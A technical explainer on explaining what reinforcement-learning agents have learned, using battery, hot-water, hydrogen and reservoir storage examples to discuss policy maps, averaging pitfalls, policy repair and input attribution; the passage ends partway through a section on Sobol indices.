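# Explaining what a reinforcement-learning agent has learned

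## Reinforcement learning, learned policies and what an explanation is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets back a number, called the reward. Over many steps it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to play board games, steer robots and run storage equipment, such as a battery that stores electricity bought from the grid and later sold back.

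Suppose such an agent has run a battery at a profit for a year. It may have learned to buy power whenever it is cheap, or to charge at night because power was cheap at night in its training data. It may also have learned to respond to something nobody had considered, such as humidity. The profit is compatible with all of these policies, and explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to determine which one the agent has learned.

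### States, actions and returns

The agent's task is usually described as a Markov decision process. The state *s* is the information the agent receives at one step. For a battery, this is typically the storage level (state of charge), the current price and perhaps a forecast. The action *a* is what the agent does, such as charging. The system then transitions to a new state *s′* with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward *r*. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include any information about the past that still matters for the future. For example, an agent without memory that sees today's price but not yesterday's cannot respond to a price trend, however long it trains.

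Wherever the agent runs a store, part of the transition is plain bookkeeping:

next level = level + inflow − outflow, with empty ≤ next level ≤ full

If the agent sells a unit this hour, it cannot sell that unit in the next. Each action therefore affects both the immediate reward and what the agent can do later, and much of the difficulty of explaining such an agent comes from the delayed effect.

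*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to run the battery of a small local grid. The state has ten numbers: the battery's charge and temperature, estimates of demand and generation, the buying and selling prices, and four numbers that encode the time of day and of year. The action is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the current surplus or shortfall that the battery handles while the main grid takes the rest. The reward combines trading gains or costs, wear on the battery, and a penalty whenever the agent's action exceeds the battery's limits. When the action exceeds those limits, the system clips it to a feasible value, so the battery may not do what the agent chose. An explanation therefore has to be clear about whether it covers the agent's choice or the battery's behavior.

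A policy *π* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities of actions. The agent's aim is a policy with the largest possible expected return, the total of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its face value. Two further quantities measure how good a situation is under a given policy:

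V(s) = the expected return from state s when the agent follows π

Q(s, a) = the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards

The link between them is Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)], where E stands for the average over what may happen next. Under the best policy the agent simply takes the action with the largest Q-value. One common method, Q-learning, estimates these numbers from experience. After every step it corrects the old estimate a little:

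Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action *a′*, and the agent's earlier estimate. α sets how much of that difference to correct. The procedure contains no rule such as "buy low, sell high". If the agent ends up following one, the rule results from many small corrections, and somebody has to find it afterwards.

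### The small battery

A battery problem small enough to solve by hand illustrates these terms. The battery holds 0, 1 or 2 units. Each hour, the price of a unit is 20 or 60 with equal probability, independent of earlier prices, and the agent sees the price before it acts. The agent can buy one unit, hold, or sell one, but it cannot buy when the battery is full or sell when it is empty. The battery loses no energy, and the discount factor is 0.9. The state consists of the storage level and the current price, so there are six states. The reward is minus the price after a purchase, the price after a sale, and zero after a hold.

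The best policy is to buy at 20 unless the battery is full, sell at 60 unless it is empty, and otherwise hold.

Under this policy, the expected return at the start of an hour, before the agent sees the price, is about 94.7 with an empty battery, 137.9 with one unit and 167.4 with two. If the battery holds one unit and the price is 20, buying costs 20 and the next hour starts with two units, so the Q-value of buying is −20 + 0.9 × 167.4, or 130.7. The Q-value of holding is 0.9 × 137.9, or 124.1, and that of selling is 20 + 0.9 × 94.7, or 105.2. Buying has the highest Q-value, although it is the only action that loses money this hour. The margin is small and depends on the discount. With a discount of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the later sale counts for too little, and the best policy never buys a second unit.

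### What a neural network changes

The small battery needs a table of only 14 Q-values, one for each action possible in each state, and anyone can read the policy from it. A table is impractical for the ten-number state of Salaorni and colleagues, because dividing each number's range into just ten steps would give ten billion states. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that takes the state as input and outputs Q-values or action probabilities. A deep Q-network outputs one Q-value for each action. Actor-critic methods train one network for the policy and another for the value.

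All states share the same weights, so a correction for one state also changes the output for others, including states the agent has never encountered. This lets the network handle ten billion states, but it also means that nobody can look up the reason for an action in the network, because no single weight has to correspond to a state or a rule. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls such systems "closed boxes" and points out that neither the engineers who build them nor the people who use them can see the reasoning.

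The more usual term is "black box", which has two senses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses it for a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. A battery controller whose vendor keeps the weights secret is a black box in the proprietary sense. If the vendor then publishes the weights, the operator can inspect every number and still not know when the battery will discharge. A proprietary model need not be complex. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, and a published model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts about as accurately. An investigator's choice of explanation methods depends on which kind of black box the model is. Some methods only require feeding in states and recording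 actions, which a secret controller may still allow, while others require the weights.

### Different strategies, the same return

An agent's return is a poor guide to its strategy. For example, two different policies can run the small battery below its full capacity and earn the same profit. A run-down policy buys at 20 when the battery is empty, sells at 60 when it has one unit, and never stores a second. A reserve policy always keeps at least one unit, buying at 20 when it has one and selling at 60 when it has two. If the run-down policy starts with an empty battery, the reserve policy starts with one unit, and both face the same prices, they buy and sell in the same hours. Both therefore earn an average profit of 10 an hour, compared with 13.3 for the best policy.

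But the two policies always choose different actions when one unit is stored. At a price of 20, the run-down policy holds and the reserve policy buys; at 60, the run-down policy sells and the reserve policy holds. In a power cut, the battery always has some charge under the reserve policy but is empty half the time under the run-down policy. The run-down policy is also optimal with a discount of 0.7, so an analyst who sees only the accounts might conclude that an agent is short-sighted when it is holding a reserve.

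The same ambiguity turns up in realistic cases. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026) includes a teaching example similar to the small battery, in which a deep Q-network receives the hour, the price, the load and the state of charge, and chooses between charging, idling and discharging. After 300 training episodes on one synthetic day, the agent cut that day's cost from $191.58 without storage to $180.19, a saving of 5.9%. With a simple cycling rule, the cost was $216.34. The agent has learned something that the cycling rule lacks. But on a single day the price is fixed by the hour, so a policy that responds to the price would save the same $11.39 as one that follows a memorised timetable. The two policies would behave differently once the tariff changed.

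A bad result is hardly more informative. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026), an agent trained for 500,000 steps ran a commercial battery for a simulated year and cost its owner €1,283.55 more than having no battery. That figure shows that the agent failed, but not what it did wrong. Its behaviour shows that it charged and discharged needlessly and timed its energy use badly against the tariff periods. One possible cause is the reward, which covered cost but did not explicitly encode missed chances to trade later.

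Chance in training is enough to produce different strategies. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) study policies from separate runs of the same algorithm on the same task, which can reach similar returns yet behave differently and have different weaknesses. They measure the average divergence between two policies' action probabilities over the states that the trained policies visit. They use a training method that holds policies closer to random choice while their value estimates are uncertain. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it cut this divergence by up to two orders of magnitude while performance remained competitive, which suggests that return alone had not determined most of the policies' behaviour.

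Behavior that the return does not determine can matter a great deal outside the simulator. The robotics paper *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* gives a clear example.

In *Emergent Dexterity* (2026), robot policies trained from different random seeds learned to insert a peg into a hole, and some of them reoriented the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This works in simulation but is prone to fail on hardware because it needs precise timing and an accurate gripper. *Emergent Dexterity* therefore chose among the seeds by adding noise to the actions and measuring how often each policy still succeeded. This success rate correlated well with performance on the real robot.

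Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour does not fully describe what it has learned. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) constructs sets of policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for instance in how much each input contributes to the choice. Combinations of these policies handled changed conditions better than single members did, which suggests that the internal differences affect behaviour when conditions change. Asking what an agent has learned therefore means asking both what it does in each state and which features of the state make it do so.

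### Kinds of explanation

An explanation in this field describes how the policy works, not how the world works, a distinction Rudin insists on. Electricity may be expensive at six in the evening because people are cooking, but that explains the price. An explanation of the agent would establish, for example, that it discharges at six because the price is high and would hold its charge if the price were low. Vouros adds a useful standard, which is that people who understand an agent can infer how likely it is to act in a certain way in given circumstances. One sentence about the small battery meets this standard, while a page of correct Q-values may not.

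Researchers have no agreed way of classifying the methods. The broadest recent attempt is *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which reviews over 250 papers published up to 2024. It classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain one action, a sequence of steps, or the whole policy.

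| Target | A question about the small battery | Main ways of answering | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did the agent buy at 20 with one unit in store? | The importance of each input; the outcomes to expect from the action | 90 |
| A sequence | Why was the battery empty by evening? | Comparison with a different course of action; the steps that mattered most; a readable description of the task | 13 |
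| The whole policy | When does the agent buy, hold and sell? | A readable policy; a summary of behaviour; a readable description of the task; visual analysis | 176 |

Far fewer methods explain a sequence of decisions than explain a single decision or the whole policy. Saulières suspects the influence of earlier work on classifiers, programs that sort single items into categories, where there is only a single decision or the whole model to explain. The gap is a problem for battery storage because an empty battery at six o'clock is usually the result of several earlier choices, each of which may look sensible by itself.

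The "How" covers both post-hoc explanation and policies that are readable by design. A post-hoc method explains a finished policy that was not built to be readable. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) trains an agent to run a building's battery, then fits a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no tests, to the agent's choices. One branch discharges the battery whenever its charge exceeds 90%. Others use the battery's power, the current price, the forecast for the next 30 minutes and, less predictably, the humidity. The tree is easy to follow, but the agent outperformed it, so the tree misses part of the agent's policy.

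Rudin regards this as a defect of post-hoc explanation in general. An explanation must be wrong somewhere unless it matches the original model completely, in which case nobody would need the original. It may also use different inputs to reach the same outputs. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends a model whose form makes it readable. In reinforcement learning, that means training the agent's policy directly as a tree, a list of rules, an equation or a short program. Of the 88 papers on readable policies in Saulières's count, 54 do this and 34 fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy.

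Other surveys classify explanations differently. Puiutta and Veith sort them by scope, local for one action and global for the policy, and by whether they are built in or produced after training. Milani and colleagues divide methods into those that rank inputs, those that trace behaviour to the learning process or the task, and those that describe long-term behaviour. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. For example, a decision tree that reproduces a policy also gives a reason for each action, but Saulières classifies it as an explanation of the whole policy because the readable policy is its main product and the reasons for individual actions follow from it.

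## Mapping actions across states and storage levels

The simplest way to see what an agent does is to feed it many states and record its actions. A policy map is a table or plot of those actions over a grid of states, and drawing one does not require access to the policy's weights. If the agent controls a storage system, one axis is usually the storage level and the other is the price, the inflow or the time of day.

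The small battery has only six states, so its map is complete. Under the best policy it looks like this:

| Price | Empty | One unit | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | buy | buy | hold |
| 60 | hold | sell | sell |

Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent whose policy has the same form. They divided the electricity price and the battery's energy level into intervals, so the policy is already a table. A network with dozens of inputs is harder to map, because a flat plot has axes for only two of them and the investigator has to decide how to handle the rest.

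### Drawing the map

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two inputs for the axes, such as storage level and price. Sensitivity indices, which measure how much each input affects the action, can guide the choice.
2. Lay a grid over them, for example 50 storage levels by 50 prices.
3. Choose values for the other inputs. The investigator can fix them at one set of values or draw many sets, either from operating records or at random from a range.
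4. Feed every resulting state to the policy and record the action. If the policy outputs probabilities, record the most probable action or the average one.
5. If there are many sets of other inputs, average the actions at each grid point.
6. Plot the result as colours or contour lines.

Let *x* stand for the two mapped inputs and *z* for all the others. With N sets of other inputs, the averaged map is

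average action at x = [π(x, z₁) + π(x, z₂) + … + π(x, z_N)] / N

A slice uses a single fixed set *z\**, such as noon on a weekday in June:

action at x = π(x, z\*)

Statisticians used both ideas on prediction models before anyone applied them to agents. They call the averaged version partial dependence. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting a separate curve for each recorded case, with that case's other inputs held fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves, and averaging can lose information.

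If buying counts as +1, holding as 0 and selling as −1, the small battery's average action over the two equally likely prices is +0.5 when empty, 0 with one unit stored and −0.5 when full. When the battery is half full, the agent buys at 20 and sells at 60, but these actions cancel in the average and make it look idle.

A much worse policy has the same averaged map. Suppose an agent buys at 20 when the battery is empty, sells at 60 when it is full, and holds at either price when it has one unit. Its averages are also +0.5, 0 and −0.5, but once it has one unit in store, it never trades again, so its long-run profit is zero. Slices at the two prices distinguish the policies. So does a map of the standard deviation around each average. With one unit in store, the standard deviation is 1 under the best policy and 0 under the policy that stops trading.

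Averaged maps can still be informative. The run-down and reserve policies earn the same profit from the same trades, so the accounts can't be used to tell them apart, but their averages with one unit in store are −0.5 and +0.5. An averaged map can mislead when the effect of a mapped input depends on an input that the map averages out, which statisticians call an interaction.

Goldstein and colleagues built an example with the same structure as the half-full battery. In 1,000 simulated cases, the output rose with the first input at a slope of about 5 when a second input was positive, and fell at the same slope when the second input was negative. The fitted model's average curve was nearly flat, as if the first input hardly mattered, but the individual curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. The same happened with data from a depression trial with 156 patients. On average, the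 fitted model predicted no difference between cognitive therapy and a drug. For individual patients, the predicted difference ranged from −3 to +3 points on the symptom scale, and the model predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

### States that the agent never meets

A policy network outputs an action for any input, including combinations of values that never occur in operation. For example, the map of the run-down policy has a column for the full battery, but an agent that follows this policy from an empty start never fully charges the battery, so nothing in its experience supports the actions in that column.

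In *Explainable AI Reinforcement Learning Agents for Residential Cost Savings*, Kumar, Mammen and Ramamritham (2019) trained agents on household batteries with capacities from 5 to 30 kWh and then swapped the batteries. Agents trained on small batteries performed badly on large ones, while agents trained on large batteries performed acceptably on small ones. Kumar and colleagues explain that an agent trained on a small battery has never encountered the higher storage levels of a large one.

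Averaging over random values for the other inputs makes the problem worse, because real inputs are correlated. Solar output is zero at midnight, and a battery that charges every night is rarely empty at dawn. An investigator who draws each input separately will query the policy about sunny midnights and include the answers in the average. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining models of complex simulations, points out that both averaged and individual curves have this weakness. It recommends accumulated local effects for correlated inputs. The method divides the range of an input into short intervals. Within each interval, it takes only the recorded cases that fall there, moves the input from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the change in output. Adding up these changes gives the curve:

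effect at x = sum, over all intervals up to x, of the average of [π(upper edge, z) − π(lower edge, z)] − a constant

The constant sets the curve's mean to zero. The method creates few impossible combinations because it moves each case only a short distance, but it still averages. For the small battery, the average action falls by 0.5 with each unit of charge, from empty to one unit and from one unit to full. After centring, the curve is again +0.5, 0, −0.5, so the half-full battery still looks idle.

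A simpler precaution is to mark on the map where the data lie. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each individual curve at the value the case actually had. In one of their tests, the training data contained no cases in which two inputs were both positive. The fitted model still predicted a smooth rise in that region, and only the missing dots showed that the rise was extrapolation. The equivalent on a policy map is to shade each cell by how often the agent visited it.

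### A map of a hot-water tank

*Using Reinforcement Learning for Demand Response of Domestic Hot Water Buffers* (De Somer, Soares and colleagues, 2017) includes a map that avoids most of these problems. The learning controller ran in six renovated houses in the Netherlands, each with solar panels, a heat pump and a 200-litre hot-water tank. It is meant to heat the water while the panels are producing. It can delay heating or heat the tank to either 45°C or 55°C. If the tank's storage level falls to zero, a backup controller starts heating regardless.

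The map shows 28 hours on one axis and the tank's storage level on the other. Shading marks the best action, and the solar forecast appears in the background. The actions shown are for that one forecast, without any averaging. Shortly before the solar peak, the policy avoids heating. Near the peak, it heats, preferably to the lower temperature first and then to the higher one. As solar output declines, it fills the tank completely if it can.

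The map also shows heating at night at some storage levels, even though the controller is supposed to use solar power. De Somer and colleagues explain that a small amount of night heating keeps the backup controller from starting a heating cycle just before noon, which it does if the tank runs low in the morning. That cycle would leave the tank with less room for solar heat. The pattern would be hard to spot without the storage axis, since a record of one night shows only that the heat pump ran.

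The training method also covered storage levels that the tank seldom reaches. For each hour, the algorithm placed 25 points across the state space and simulated 200 samples of hot-water use at each, so few cells in the map lack training data. But the data came from a learned model of the household, so the map is only as reliable as that model. The map also goes out of date quickly because the controller retrained every hour.

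The field trial supports the main pattern on the map. Over four months, De Somer and colleagues alternated weekly between the learned controller and an ordinary thermostat. The controller used 16.9% of solar production to heat water, compared with 6.3% for the thermostat. The researchers did not separately test the explanation of the night heating. They could do so by removing the backup controller from the model and retraining. If the explanation is right, the night heating should disappear.

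### Kang and colleagues' battery and electrolyser

Kang, Kang and colleagues (2022) used averaged maps to examine an agent with a far larger store in *Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy*. The simulated plant runs on curtailed energy, the wind and solar power that Californian generators could have produced but had to hold back because of oversupply. It has a 1,500 MWh battery that can charge or discharge at up to 450 MW, and an electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen. Every hour the agent decides how much to charge or discharge the battery and how much energy to send to the electrolyser. Electricity from the battery sells at a price that varies by the hour, and hydrogen sells at a constant $6 a kilogram. The reward is the profit minus a heavy penalty for trying to overfill the battery or draw more than it holds. The simulator also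 limits such actions to what is feasible.

Kang and colleagues trained two versions on hourly data for 2020. One receives the curtailed energy of the past 24 hours, and the other receives a perfect forecast for the next 24. An optimiser given the whole year's data in advance made $111 million. The version with past data earned about 90% of that, and the one with forecasts about 94%. On data for 2019 and 2021, which neither version was trained on, profits ranged from the high 80s to the low 90s as a percentage of each year's optimum.

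Kang and colleagues mapped the agent's actions against two inputs at a time, averaging over 2,000 samples at each pair of values. One pair of maps plots actions against curtailed energy and storage level, with electricity prices chosen at random. The agent charges the battery more when more energy arrives and when the battery is emptier. At low storage levels, given enough energy, it charges at full power whatever the price. When the battery is less than half full, the electrolyser makes very little hydrogen until about 450 MWh arrives in the hour, the most the battery can absorb, and then production jumps. The agent therefore fills the battery first and makes hydrogen from the surplus.

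The other pair of maps has price and storage level on the axes, with random amounts of curtailed energy. The agent's actions depend heavily on the storage level and very little on the price, though it discharges somewhat more at high prices.

Kang and colleagues also followed the agent through one day in 2021 that had two peaks of curtailed energy instead of the usual one. During the first peak, the agent charged the battery, then started the electrolyser when more energy arrived than the battery could take. Just before the battery was full, the agent discharged it while running the electrolyser at its maximum. It discharged the battery again at 16:00, although the battery was not full. Kang and colleagues interpret the 16:00 discharge as making room for the second peak. They also say the agent delayed a sale from 15:00 to 17:00 to get a higher price.

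They draw two separate conclusions from the maps, that the agent "follows human intuitions" and that it has learned logical criteria for its decisions instead of memorising the best action for particular states. The results for 2019 and 2021 are good evidence against memorisation, and better evidence than the maps, since a network that had only memorised 2020 would probably have done much worse in other years.

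The evidence for human-like logic is weaker, because the study includes no human operator's decisions for comparison. It includes the optimiser's schedule, but Kang and colleagues did not plot it on the same axes. They say that electricity is worth more than hydrogen at the prices they used, so any policy with a nearly optimal profit would probably fill the battery first. The step at 450 MWh shows that the agent found this priority, but not that it did so in the way an expert would.

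Some of the agent's behaviour may reflect the penalty more than the economics. Kang and colleagues say the agent discharged the battery just before it was full to avoid the penalty. A human operator could have stopped charging and waited for a better price.

The most doubtful reading is that the agent's actions depend only weakly on price. At a given price and storage level, the agent charges in random samples with plenty of curtailed energy and discharges in those with little. Averaging cancels out these opposite actions, as it does for the half-full small battery. Kang and colleagues note that averaging removes extreme values from the map, yet they still interpret the flat pattern as a sign that price matters less. On the day in 2021 that they describe, the agent delays a sale by two hours to get a better price, which suggests that it does respond to price.

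A slice at zero curtailed energy could resolve this. The battery can charge only from curtailed energy, so the agent could only hold or discharge there, and nothing would cancel out a response to price.

The other inputs are also a problem. The version with six hours of data has 20 inputs: storage level, remaining capacity, and six values each for electricity price, hydrogen price and curtailed energy. By the same count, the 24-hour version has 74. Kang and colleagues describe how they varied the price and the curtailed energy, but not how they set the rest of the 24-hour sequences. If they drew each hour independently, many of the 2,000 samples describe days that no tariff or weather would produce.

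The explanation of the discharge at 16:00 can also be tested directly by deleting the second peak from the forecast, leaving everything else unchanged and querying the policy again. If the agent was making room for the peak, it should no longer discharge. Kang and colleagues have published their code and trained networks, so anyone can try this.

### Maps and known optimal policies

For simple stores, researchers have proved what the best policy looks like, which provides a firmer standard than intuition for checking a learned map. In *Optimal control of end-user energy storage*, van de Ven, Hegde and colleagues (2012) studied a battery that buys electricity at varying prices and later supplies its owner's demand. They proved that the best policy has two thresholds for each combination of price, demand and conditions such as the time of day. When the stored energy is below the lower threshold,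 the battery charges to that level, or as close as its limits allow. When the stored energy is above the upper threshold, the battery discharges to that level. Between the two, it does nothing. The thresholds reflect the marginal value of storage, which is the extra return expected from one more unit in store.

If the battery loses no energy, the two thresholds merge into a single target level. The small battery fits this pattern. Its target is two units at a price of 20 and zero at a price of 60. On a map with storage level on one axis, the actions should therefore change from charge to hold to discharge as the level rises. If the agent charges at a higher storage level than one where it discharges for the same price, it may have learned a poor policy.

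Wang and Zhang showed that, when prices are known, the most profitable schedule uses only three actions: charging at the maximum rate or until the battery is full, discharging at the maximum rate or until it is empty, and doing nothing. *On the Economic Value and Price-Responsiveness of Ramp-Constrained Storage* finds the same three actions for a store that begins empty and whose capacity is a whole multiple of the most it can charge in one step.

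These results help interpret the gradual slopes on Kang and colleagues' maps. An agent that always chose either full power or nothing would still produce a smooth slope after averaging, because each point would show the share of samples in which it charged. But the agent's actions could also vary gradually. The battery can charge no faster than curtailed energy arrives, and its capacity is 3⅓ times its hourly limit, so a partial charge is sometimes unavoidable. Plotting the 2,000 individual actions at one point could distinguish these cases, which the averaged map cannot do.

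Practical trading rules also have price thresholds. *Reachability Guarantees for Energy Arbitrage* (2026) describes a battery operator who commits to a schedule a day ahead but may change it as real-time prices become known. The operator has a limited number of charges and discharges, each with its own price threshold. The thresholds are spaced to guarantee a minimum profit relative to what perfect foresight would earn. Such a policy should look like a staircase on a map of price against storage level.

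A mismatch with theory can come from the decision tree used to explain the agent, rather than from the agent itself. The tree in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* applies its 90% rule at any price, but the threshold result implies that a nearly full battery should often hold when electricity is cheap. The tree's only outcomes are charge and discharge, so it could not show holding even if the agent did it often.

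For reservoirs, the corresponding benchmark is hedging. The simplest rule for a water-supply reservoir is to release everything users demand until the water runs out. Hedging means cutting the release while some water is left, which causes a small shortage now but lowers the risk of a severe one later. On a plot of release against available water, a hedging rule's line drops below demand before the reservoir is empty.

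Xu, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Hydropower Reservoir Operation*, trained an agent for the Huanren reservoir in north-eastern China. Every ten days, the agent chooses the turbines' output based on the time of year, the water level and the inflow forecast for the next ten days. In one worked example, its choice resembles hedging. With the water at 292 metres, the largest output yields 5.5 MWh immediately and an expected 5.6 MWh later. The agent chooses a smaller output, which yields 5.0 MWh immediately and an expected 6.3 MWh later, because the total is higher.

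It is harder to tell whether the agent does this generally. Xu and colleagues simulated 30 years of observed inflows and plotted the releases against water level and against inflow, rather than querying the policy on a grid, so every plotted state can occur. The median release rises with inflow but hardly changes with the water level. This does not show that the agent fails to save water when the level is low, because the plot against water level combines all seasons and inflows. A low level before the summer rains calls for a different release from the same level before a dry winter, and the two can cancel out. Separate maps of level against inflow for each part of the year would give a clearer answer.

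Xu and colleagues also compare the water levels in two years. The agent released more water in May of the wet year 2010 than in May of the dry year 2002, which they describe as anticipating the inflows in July and August. But the agent's forecast covers only ten days, so it did not include those inflows. The agent can learn that summers are usually wet, but that applies equally to both years. The difference must come from the water level and inflow in May, which may or may not help predict the summer's inflows.

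### Repairing a policy after mapping it

*Control Policy Correction Framework for Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Arbitrage Strategies* (Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) describes how errors were found on a map of an agent's policy and then corrected. The agent trades on the Belgian imbalance price, which companies pay or receive when their electricity use or production differs from their schedule. Each price covers a quarter-hour and becomes final only when that quarter-hour ends, so the agent works from a provisional price. Every two minutes it charges or discharges at full power, or does nothing. Its state is the provisional price, the storage level, the month, the quarter-hour of the day and the minute within the quarter-hour.

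The maps plot the action against price and storage level for fixed months and times. At ordinary prices, they mostly show sensible boundaries between actions. At extreme prices, the actions become erratic. At 10:00 in November, the agent sometimes held or even charged when the price was above €1,000 per MWh. At 20:00 in January, it sometimes discharged when the price was below −€400, so it paid to deliver energy when it could have been paid to charge. Averaging cannot have produced these oddities, because each map holds the month and time fixed.

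Such prices are rare. In 2023, 3% of prices were below −€200 and 0.04% were above €1,000. Karimi Madahi and colleagues blame the training method, which tends to overestimate the Q-values of actions the agent has seldom tried. A single overestimate can determine the action and, through the Q-learning update, spread to other states.

To repair the policy, they trained a smaller network to imitate it, a process called distillation, while enforcing three constraints:

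- At or below −€500 per MWh, the battery charges.
- At or above €1,500 per MWh, it discharges.
- If it charges at some price and storage level, it also charges at any lower price or storage level, and likewise it never moves from discharging towards charging as the price or the level rises.

The third constraint accounts for most of the change in the map because it applies at every price. The other two use extreme values so that they don't alter the agent's main trading boundaries. The repair removed the erratic patches from the published maps.

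After the correction, average daily profit per MWh of battery capacity on test days from 2023 rose 3.2%, from €450.9 to €465.2. A simple rule that charged below €11 and discharged above €179 earned €341.1. Karimi Madahi and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of bad actions in rare states. That cannot fully explain it, because the day they examine in detail shows a mistake at ordinary prices. On 29 September, the original agent charged at about €130 and then did nothing for an hour and a half while the price was mostly around €70. The corrected agent charged throughout and had more energy to sell at the late-morning peak. The researchers report single profit figures without a range across training runs, so it is uncertain how much of the 3.2% would recur.

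The repair also does not guarantee that the deployed network will obey the constraints in every state. During training, an extra layer enforces the constraints on the output by solving a small optimisation problem. This layer is too slow for convenient use in operation, so the deployed network runs without it. Training encourages the network to satisfy the constraints by itself, but the published maps cover only a few months and times of day.

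Karimi Madahi and colleagues then ran the corrected agent for a week in January 2024 on a 4 kW, 8 kWh home battery in a test house in Ghent. The agent earned €5.6 a day, 6.7% less than in a simulation with the same prices. Calculation, communication and the battery's response took about ten seconds of each two-minute step. The price feed also failed for one night, and frequent switching heated the battery and reduced its efficiency. The trial shows that the controller can run on real equipment, but it does not test the repair, because the original agent did not run alongside the corrected one.

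### Errors and discoveries

The third constraint can be wrong, even though it seems obvious. Van de Ven and colleagues give an example with prices of 1, 2, 3 and 4. After a price of 1, the next price is 1 or 3 with equal probability. After 2 it is always 1, after 3 always 4, and after 4 always 2. The best policy fills the battery at a price of 3 and uses it up at a price of 2. This looks backwards on a map, but it is correct because the price always rises after 3 and falls after 2. A repair that required more charging at lower prices would remove the right action.

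The constraint's rule for storage level deserves more trust than its rule for price. In van de Ven and colleagues' model, the best policy always moves from charging towards discharging as the storage level rises. The price rule holds if prices are independent from one hour to the next, but real prices seldom are. The rise in profit in the Belgian case suggests that the constraint removed more bad actions than good ones, though some of the actions it removed may have been good.

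Some odd actions are arbitrary choices between options that cost the same in training, rather than errors or discoveries. Kumar and colleagues noticed that one of their household agents occasionally charged and discharged at random within a period of constant price. Training did not discourage this because their simulation ignored energy losses and wear, so it made no difference to the cost. On a real battery the same behaviour would cost money, as the overheating in Ghent suggests.

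An investigator can judge a surprising action by simulating both it and the expected action many times from the same state, with the same later prices and the same policy afterwards. In the small battery with a discount of 0.7, the best action with a full battery and a price of 20 is to sell, which is surprising because 20 is the lower of the two prices. Selling has a Q-value of 57.3, compared with 54.1 for holding. The agent's choice follows from the discount, so anyone who wants different behavior should change the discount.

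This test is weakest for rare states, where errors are most likely. A frequency of 0.04% amounts to about 14 quarter-hours a year, too few to establish what usually happens after a Belgian price above €1,000. The break-even price can still be calculated. The simulated battery returns 90% of the energy it takes in, so electricity bought at €1,000 must later sell for more than €1,111 to make a profit. Charging at such a price therefore pays off only if an even rarer price follows. Holding at €1,000 is easier to defend, but only if there is some reason to expect a higher price before the space is next needed for charging.

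## Measuring which inputs drive the agent's actions

A policy map shows two inputs at a time, but one version of Kang and colleagues' agent has 74 inputs. Attribution is more compact because it gives each input one number for how much it contributed to an action. Investigators mainly use three measures. Gradients show how the action changes when an input changes slightly, Sobol shares divide the variation in the agent's actions among its inputs, and Shapley values divide a single action among them. The measures can rank the same inputs differently.

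### Gradients

The gradient is the slope of the policy's output with respect to an input. For input *j* in state *s*, the sensitivity is

g_j(s) = |∂π(s) / ∂s_j|

and averaging over N sampled states gives one score per input:

G_j = [g_j(s₁) + g_j(s₂) + … + g_j(s_N)] / N

The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so anyone with the weights can get the gradients for all inputs with little computation. If a vendor keeps the weights secret, an investigator can estimate each gradient by changing one input slightly, querying the policy again and dividing the change in the action by the change in the input.

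The small battery's policy is a table, so it has no gradients. The nearest equivalent is the change in the action between neighbouring entries, again counting buying as +1, holding as 0 and selling as −1. Raising the price from 20 to 60 lowers the action by 1 if the battery is empty or full and by 2 if it holds one unit. The average drop is 4/3 over a price difference of 40, or 1/30 per unit of price. Adding a unit of charge lowers the action by 1/2 on average. By these figures, storage matters fifteen times as much as price. But if both inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, the average drops become 4/3 for price and 1 for storage, so price matters more. Gradient scores for inputs with different units therefore depend on how the investigator scales them.

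Gradients also miss thresholds. Suppose a network buys at any price below 40 and sells at any price above it. The gradient of its action with respect to price is zero at 20 and at 60, although price alone determines the action. This is a particular problem for storage, because the most profitable schedules for simple storage systems switch between full power and zero.

### Sobol shares

Sobol shares, or Sobol indices, cover the whole range of an input instead of the slope at one point. They treat the inputs as random and measure how much of the action's variance each input accounts for. If *a* is the action, the share for price is

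S_price = Var(E[a | price]) / Var(a)

where E[a | price] is the average action at a given price, taken over all the other inputs. With two independent inputs, whatever the separate shares leave over is due to their interaction:

S_interaction = 1 − S_price − S_storage

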